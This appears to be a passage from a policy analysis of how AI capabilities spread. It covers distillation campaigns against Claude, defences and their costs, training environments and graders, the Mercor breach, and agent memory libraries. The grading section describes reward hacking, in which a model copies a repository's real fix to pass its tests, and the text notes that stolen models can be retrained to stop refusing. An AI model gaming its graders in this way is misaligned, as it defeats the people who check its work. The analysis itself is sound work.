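| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

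Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical traces, including request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

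Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. At $15 per million tokens, which most hosts charged for Kimi K3 in July, the campaigns' tokens would cost between $2 million and $6 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for little more than an experiment.

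In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

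### Checking the agencies' list against release dates

The advisory lists the American models that each company copied, but some of them came out too late for the use it describes.

| Claim in the advisory | Release dates | Is it possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others to train V3 and R1, between late 2024 and mid-2025 | V3: December 2024. R1: January 2025. GPT-5: August 2025. Sonnet 4.5: September 2025 | Not for the original V3 and R1, and not by mid-2025 |
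| MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro and others to improve M2 | M2: October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro: November 2025 | Only for a later version of M2 |
| Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 | GPT-4o: May 2024. Kimi K2: July 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 | Fable 5: June 9, 2026. Kimi K3: July 16, 2026 | Only in the last weeks before release |

Of the twelve models on DeepSeek's list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 several times during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those updates, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fall outside the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an American model whose weights are openly available rather than restricted.

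The claim about Kimi K3 matters most, because K3 was the strongest open-weight model of its time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended Fable 5 on June 12, after the US government put export controls on it, and restored it on July 1. That left Moonshot about 18 days with the model before K3's release. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record.

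Xia's joke answers a stronger claim than the agencies made. Moonshot could have trained most of K3 earlier and added some of Fable 5's answers at the end, and MiniMax had shown how quickly a company can start collecting answers from a new model. But Lambert describes training on copied answers as the first step in a long process that also involves filtering, more examples and reinforcement learning, and he concludes that training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3. That seems right, and the older Claude models on Moonshot's list are much more plausible teachers.

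These mistakes make the advisory a poor guide to which data went into which model, but they don't clear the companies. Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is independent of the list, and Lambert also thinks copying explains why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. Earlier, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the base model's training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

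China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is fair for Fable 5 and K3 but weak for campaigns that lasted months. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the government also raised the lack of evidence.

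### How much of the progress distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. This doesn't follow, because a company can collect billions of tokens and gain little from them. The agencies also give no estimate of how much worse the models would be without the copied data.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, points out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't produce a whole model. The student model's developer still has to pre-train a base model or get one from somebody else.

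A researcher at the AI company Zyphra makes a similar argument about training after pre-training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copied examples mostly give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts. Progress is usually limited by the supply of varied tasks and graders that are hard to cheat, which a company has to build or buy.

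Starting from a teacher's examples is useful because reinforcement learning can't reward a model that never succeeds. But a developer can do without a teacher by having the model try each problem many times and training it on the few attempts that work. DeepSeek went further and trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71%, though its text was often hard to read and the method used more computing than starting from examples.

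Chinese companies could also pay people to write the examples, but copying a model is cheaper. The Zyphra researcher notes that American developers spend billions of dollars on worked solutions from human experts, and that China has plenty of experts too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the models they copy would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the data of a large technology group.

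Anthropic makes the strongest claim on the other side, that the rapid advances of these companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Unlike outside researchers, Anthropic can see the requests, but it can't see what the companies did with the answers. It also competes with them and favours the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines.

Benchmark scores don't establish how much copying has helped Chinese models catch up. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger defences, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index from Epoch AI. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If copying were driving the convergence, the gap should have kept shrinking during 2025, when the agencies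 say more companies began copying, although it might have grown even more without the copying. SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February count, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. The count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have copied much more from other companies' models. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that progress depends mainly on the volume of copying. Sokhansanj wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities.

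A good study would train the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Until somebody does this at scale, the most reasonable view is that distillation saves these companies months and money on particular skills, especially ones that are new to them. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A first set of answers from a frontier model would help a follower much more there than in school mathematics, where good teacher models are easy to find. Lambert expects the overall effect to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

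### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's low training cost has become part of this argument. The figure, about $5.6 million, comes from the company's technical report on V3, which multiplies 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Post-training accounted for only 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000. The company said that the total excludes earlier research. It also leaves out salaries and the difference in cost between renting chips by the hour and buying a cluster.

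Commentators often misattribute the figure to R1, as does Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. R1 started from the finished V3 base model, and DeepSeek later put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours.

NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. They don't estimate that cost, but if it means what DeepSeek paid, it was probably small. By Lambert's assumptions, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained at most 3.75 billion tokens, which would cost about $56,000 at $15 per million. DeepSeek would have had to buy a hundred times as many tokens to double the published figure. The figure also omits research and hardware, which cost much more.

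The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean the cost of creating the data. A teacher model's answers are cheap because its developer has already paid to train it, so what a follower spends is a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier first.

### Starting from an open-weight model

Someone who can't afford pre-training can download an open-weight model and post-train it for the skill they want. This doesn't require access to a closed model, and it gets cheaper every time a company releases a stronger open-weight base model.

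In November 2025, the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which it had post-trained for $7,800 from a small open-weight model specialised in mathematics. The post-training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 80.3%, slightly above the original R1, which is about 400 times larger. On the science test GPQA, it scored only 46.7% to R1's 71.5%. A small model can evidently learn to reason well about contest problems, but it cannot store as much knowledge as a large one.

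A group that wants help with real attacks would therefore start from a larger model, which costs more to train. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, while R1 uses 37 billion. If post-training costs grow in proportion, repeating R1's $294,000 of post-training on K3 would cost about $830,000. This rough estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and the training tasks, but it puts serious post-training of a near-frontier model just within the $1 million budget of the criminal group in RAND's third category.

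Open-weight models can be teachers as well as starting points. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. This was legal, and Moonshot could not have stopped it, since anyone can run K2.5 on their own servers. Even if Claude and GPT were perfectly protected, distillers could still use open-weight teachers that are only a few months behind.

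### Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Developers look for distillation in patterns of requests. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The company uses automated classifiers to detect both such patterns and attempts to draw out a model's reasoning. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

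Distillers can stay below any limit on a single account by using more accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Banning accounts achieves little while resellers can replace them within hours, as Just Security points out. The developer therefore has to find connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

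False alarms are a serious problem because honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones run by distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will also block legitimate use.

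Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, suggest checking the identity of customers who use a lot of computing, much as banks do. This would make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts and would spare casual users. But it would burden small companies and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous. Anthropic has already tightened checks on its programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers, which it says fraudsters exploited most.

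If a developer hides a model's reasoning, no customer can check how the model reached an answer. Hiding it completely is also hard, because the developer has to protect the reasoning in every feature that stores it or passes it on. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reports a flaw that the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, a process that shortens the record of a long session so that the model can continue working. The flaw let researchers move reasoning records from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distilling a rival model cheaper.

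The agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. This seems the worst of the defences for ordinary users. A customer whose account is blocked by mistake can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets slightly worse code or analysis may never find out. The agencies say the most advanced distillers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes, so the altered answers may mislead innocent customers instead.

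Sharing information has fewer drawbacks. If Anthropic identifies a reseller's payment details or servers, OpenAI and Google can look for the same ones without making their services worse. Toner favours this approach partly because it also helps against hackers and scammers. She cautions that a narrow focus on distillation could take resources away from defending against other threats, including theft of the weights.

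### What weight security can still protect

Limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal a terabyte file, but they don't protect against distillation. The 20-billion-token training set for Olmo 3 would take up roughly 80 gigabytes as text, about a twentieth of the size of the Kimi K3 download. More importantly, a distiller's data leaves the servers as ordinary answers to customers, and a developer can't stop sending those answers without closing the service.

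But a distiller can copy only what the teacher model answers. If a service refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, a student model can't learn the explanation from its responses. Someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing and ask again. Weight security therefore still matters a great deal for knowledge that a service can withhold without making the product less useful, as it largely can with the most dangerous parts of biology.

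Hacking skill is harder to withhold because a model that is good at finding and repairing software faults has most of the skill needed to exploit them, and customers pay for that repair work. Distillers can collect the model's answers to ordinary programming tasks in bulk and train a student that is also better at attacks. Anthropic warns that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. If the student's developer publishes its weights, everyone else gets the skill without those safeguards.

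Weight security protects a model best before anyone outside the company can use it. Until then, competitors can't copy the model's answers to customers, so a thief has to get into the weights or the developer's internal systems. A developer can extend this period by selling a dangerous model only to customers it has checked, but it then gives up revenue, and some defenders who would have used the model can't. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop offering general access to its models, and a competitor may start collecting a model's answers within a day of that access going on sale.

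## Training environments, graders and proprietary data

A developer can improve a model beyond what it learns from copied answers by training it on tasks with automatic graders. These tasks and graders take skilled people a long time to make, but because they are mostly ordinary software and text, anyone with access can copy them in minutes. Outside contractors make many of them, so some of a leading developer's most useful training material may be stored on the servers of a start-up with fewer than 20 employees.

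### How a model learns from a graded task

A model might, for example, be trained to repair a date function that crashes on 29 February. The task is a written instruction to fix the fault. The environment is a sealed-off copy of the software repository, with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. The grader is a set of tests that the model can't see. *SERA* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to run the tests before and after the repair and accept it only if tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass now fails. The second condition rules out a repair that stops the crash by breaking something else.

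The model attempts the task many times. In the training that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, each update of the weights uses 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each reward with the average for the same task:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, m is the mean reward over all attempts at the task, and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 64 attempts succeed, A is about +3.9 for each success and −0.26 for each failure. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, in proportion to A, and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. After thousands of updates, the model more often does whatever tended to work, such as reproducing the crash before editing the code.

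If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, although the attempts use just as much computing. Tasks therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want at least 2% to 3% of attempts to succeed. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

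The grader also has to be hard to cheat. A model might search the repository's later history, find the real repair and copy it, and training would reward it for searching. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this "reward hacking" as the most important mark of quality. Achieving it takes many rounds of revision, they said, and someone who steals a finished grader avoids that work.

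### Grading work that has no automatic test

No test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, as iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) points out. Developers first dealt with this through reward models, the models that learn to predict which answers people prefer. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they fit people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

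If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer A. But *Feeding the machine* calls such preferences a crude signal. People may well prefer a confident answer that is wrong. According to iFeng, chatbots trained on ratings became very good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for real work.

A written rubric is more specific. An expert lists what a good answer must contain, and another model checks each attempt against the list. A rubric for valuing a company might give three points for a sensible discount rate, two for noticing a debt in a footnote and one for a clear summary. An analysis that misses only the debt would earn four points out of six. The expert spends a few hours writing the rubric, and the model can use it to grade thousands of attempts.

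Those hours are expensive. iFeng follows Katya, a writer who lost work to AI and then found work at Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal, and each task took hours. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a larger Mercor job, in which 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers each spent five to ten days building simulated firms. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time alone would cost $1 million to $2 million. Someone also has to check the work, partly because contractors may be tempted to have a language model do their tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this supervision was harder than finding the experts.

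### What developers buy, and what they can get for free

Most prices come from interviews. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives the figure for simple websites, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives the Chinese figure.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
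| Detailed replica of an application like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |
| Record of one complete work process, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |

Total spending is much less certain. The best-known figure is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions a year and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still be less than half the amount discussed.

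Mercor's accounts are firmer evidence of demand for expert work in general. 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

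Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling training environments, most of them with one to three customers. They believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen. OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites, which it can reuse for later models. Developers also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

Many training environments are public. The company Prime Intellect runs an open Environments Hub, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists several research collections of coding tasks. One of these, SWE-smith, has tens of thousands of tasks made by inserting faults into working code. Another collection, SWE-rebench, started from 450,000 code changes on GitHub and automatically filtered them down to 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A newcomer can therefore download about as many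 coding tasks as a leading Chinese developer used in late 2025, though they may not be as well chosen. Money and secrecy matter more for office work and other fields where little has been published.

### How much skill a set of environments adds

*Agent-World* (2026) measured how training environments affect capability by training the same model on different numbers of them, from none to 1,978. The average score across four kinds of tool use, such as searching the web and querying a database, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose sharply between 10 and 500 environments, with diminishing gains from the remaining 1,500 or so.

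A model trained in more environments may also get more practice. *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains a model to plan a courier's working day, separates the two effects by fixing the amount of practice at 2,400 attempts. Spreading those attempts over eight city maps instead of one raised the courier's income in testing by 61%. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 with the same number of examples improved performance only modestly.

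Adding environments can also make a model worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) gave a model 256 training examples per environment, so more environments meant more training data. The model's success rate peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. On unfamiliar environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6%. A thief who copied a contractor's entire library would therefore still have to find out which parts to use, something the developer has probably learned by experiment.

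Published gains often come from both practice and copying examples. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter model that went from solving 6.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, to 38%, but its training included examples from a stronger model. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports the gain from practice (reinforcement learning) separately. This step raised a small model's score on the same benchmark from 27.6% to 33.4% after the model had already learned from examples.

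That is a useful gain but not a new level of ability. It may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and get far more practice. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the relationship between environments and capability as an open question. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from the American company Surge "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but they give no measurement.

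### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor confirmed on March 31 that it was affected. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach.

It is less clear what the hackers took. They claimed to have 4 terabytes of data, including profiles of job candidates, source code and the keys that let programs log in to other services, but AI Directory noted that Mercor had not confirmed the files were real. Nolan (2026) called the reported exposure of customers' datasets and secret AI projects unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) made a stronger claim in its headline, but it relied on Wired,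 which reported only that the hackers may have obtained training methods.

The evidence about contractors' personal information is better. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and mentions biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims. The screenshots could also matter to developers, because Mercor had contractors install monitoring software, and screenshots taken while they wrote rubrics may show the text of those rubrics.

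The breach is documented to have leaked personal data and may also have leaked training material. Meta took that possibility seriously enough to pause its work with Mercor. A spokesman confirmed the pause to reporters (BHRRC reproduces the statement), and it was still in force in July. Other customers evidently stayed, since Mercor's revenue kept growing. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor also bought Deeptune, a maker of environments, in July. Mercor, though recently hacked, therefore now holds more of this material than before.

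If the hackers' claim is true, they took more than twice as much data as is in the Kimi K3 download. A developer's strict limits on what leaves its own servers don't protect data held by a contractor.

An earlier leak, in July 2025, was smaller but more specific. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* records two leaked documents, one on training and safety guidelines and another listing websites that contractors training Anthropic's models could and could not use. Even a data supplier that leaks nothing knows what its customers are trying to improve. Kourabi and Patel write that several developers mostly stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most.

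### Who could be kept from using them

Chinese developers can currently buy environments from American companies, so they don't need to steal them. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, that figure came from two data entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers much more than environments. It may also be too high, since Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts the whole Chinese budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they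 bring in under 1% of revenue.

Dagher wants the US government to stop these sales. Four American companies have over 75% of the market, by one industry count that Dagher cites, and they serve a handful of well-known customers, so Dagher is right that checking buyers would be far easier than checking millions of chatbot users. But it is doubtful that a ban would hold Chinese developers back for long, because Alibaba and ByteDance already recruit teachers, engineers and other professionals directly for 100 to 500 yuan a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The weak point is the quality of the Chinese data. Huxiu describes Chinese suppliers who prepare the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest, though buyers now test whether each supplier's data helps and blacklist those whose data doesn't.

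For smaller groups, the obstacle is computing power. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) mentions that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder on 20,000 environments running in parallel. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. At that rate, a criminal group with $1 million could train on about 400 tasks. Shorter tasks cost less. For example, 64 attempts at $1 each, repeated five times, cost $320. Such a group would have little use for a stolen library of office work, but it could use a few hundred hacking tasks with reliable graders to train an open-weight model. Collections of such hacking tasks deserve stricter protection than their size or price suggests.

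Environments also stop being useful for training a model once it has mastered their tasks. But tasks that a frontier model solves every time may be the right difficulty for the weaker model a thief is training, so old environments can still be worth stealing.

Developers can also renew them. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reworks existing environments so that tasks depend on one another and need more preparatory steps. On one benchmark, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67% to 28.57%. Models that trained on solutions to the reworked tasks did better than models that trained on the originals in all nine comparisons. *CompoWorld* (2026) gets variety by combining simulated services, such as a mailbox and a calendar. With n services taken K at a time, the number of combinations is

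N = n! / (K! (n − K)!)

so 50 services taken four at a time give 230,300. Most of those combinations will teach a model much the same things, but a company that has built 50 good services won't run short of new tasks for a while.

Models increasingly build the environments too. *EnvFactory* (2026) used 85 automatically generated environments with 2,575 tasks, and its models outperformed others that had trained on far larger collections. However, one researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model produce buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Kourabi and Patel expect generated rubrics to become more reliable as models improve. If they are right, keeping environments secret will offer less protection, and guarding the weights of strong models will matter more, because a thief can have a stolen model write new environments.

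## Agent memory, skill libraries and experience records

Training environments improve an agent by changing its model's weights. An agent can also improve without changing the weights, by saving notes, code and records of past attempts in its experience store and rereading them later. In several experiments, a weaker model with such a store matched or beat a stronger model without one, so a thief might want the store even without the model that wrote it.

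A model with fixed weights can learn a good deal within a session from its context window, the text it can read at one time. The next session starts with an empty window, so an agent needs a store to keep what it learned. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new memories and rely on diaries and notebooks instead.

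### One cycle of learning

Suppose someone asks an agent at an online shop when a customer placed their first order. In the system that Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe, the agent would go through five steps:

1. The system turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the past tasks with the most similar embeddings. It adds the notes from those tasks to the model's instructions.
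2. The agent attempts the task. It opens the order history, finds the oldest order on the first page and reports its date.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. The history had more pages, so it marks this attempt as a failure.
4. The model writes a few short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a lesson, such as checking for further pages before naming the oldest item.
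5. The system adds the notes to the store, where a later question about old invoices may bring them up.

The system never receives the right answer. The judge was correct only 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, but the agent's success rate hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, describe an agent of this kind with a formula:

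π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the situation, M is the store and c is one stored case. The chance that the system retrieves c is μ, and the chance that the model takes action a after reading it is p. Multiplying μ by p for each case and adding the results gives π, the overall chance of that action. The agent learns by changing M, and sometimes μ, while p stays fixed. Someone who steals M has to use it with another model, which may act less sensibly after reading the same case.

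### What saved experience adds

An influential early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It wrote a program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and used error messages to correct it. Once another copy of GPT-4 confirmed that the program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library, and later programs could build on it. When tested on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library's main benefit was speed, as Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with it and 26 to 36 without it.

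The later system ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 40.5% to 48.8%. An older method that saves only successful routines reached 44.1%. On the shopping tasks, the agent scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores lessons in a "playbook" of separate entries, each with counts of how often it has helped or misled the model. One copy of the model attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into small additions to the playbook. The method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps such as email, from 42.4% to 59.4%. A leading method for improving a model's instructions reached 46.4%.

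Making small additions to a model's store is safer than having the model rewrite all of it, because a rewrite can ruin it. In one run with an earlier system, a rewrite shrank the store from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no store.

Memento saves cases, each recording the task, the plan and whether the plan worked. Using these cases raised the agent's scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on three sets of questions unlike those it had practised on. The agent did best when it retrieved four cases at a time. With about 3,000 practice questions, new cases soon stopped helping much.

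*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. GPT-6-Astra controlled a simulated robot and rewrote a text file of at most 32 kilobytes after each practice attempt, with up to 15 attempts per task. The file then stayed fixed during testing. Across 510 test scenes, the model succeeded 81.7% of the time with the file and 46.7% without it. On high-precision tasks, the file raised its success rate from 11.3% to 82.5%. The test scenes varied the objects, backgrounds and layouts, but the model had practised the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that it would do as well on new ones.

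Some of what looks like learning from stored experience is only the effect of repeated attempts. Over five rounds on one benchmark, Memento's score rose from 80.5% to 85.4%, but a version without its bank of stored cases rose from 78.7% to 84.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the stored cases, probably from trying again.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by giving agents the same amount of time on robot tasks with and without a library. The library added an average of 12 points where a model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it, but only 3 points below that range and 0.9 above it. This is because weak models write little worth saving, while strong models have little room to improve. If stolen libraries follow the same pattern, they will be most useful to people whose own model can almost do the job.

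### What another model can do with a stolen store

A thief with no frontier model would probably use the store with an open-weight one. Researchers have often tested whether one model can use what another has saved, and it usually can. In the robot experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library on RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks. It scored 42.4% with the library it had written and 60.6% with one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The last score was almost as high as Opus 5's own score without a library.

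People can also write skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) collected skills written by human experts for 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. The skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks.

The table compares weaker models that have a store with stronger models that don't.

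| Test | Weaker model with a store | Stronger model without one | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot tasks (RoboLab) | Kimi K3, its own library: 51.9% | GPT-5.6-sol: 46.9% | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Robot tasks (RoboLab) | GPT-5.6-sol, Opus 5's library: 60.6% | Opus 5: 61.9% | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Professional tasks (SkillsBench) | GLM 5.1, human-written skills: 58.4% | GPT-5.5: 51.5% | Li and colleagues |
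| Websites (WebArena) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, its own notes: 48.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 46.7% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, its own notes: 38.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 54.0% | Ouyang and colleagues |

A store can evidently make up for a modest difference between models, but it didn't close the gap of almost 20 points in software repair, where the notes added less than 5. When the stronger model also uses a store, it usually leads again. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 67.3% with the human-written skills.

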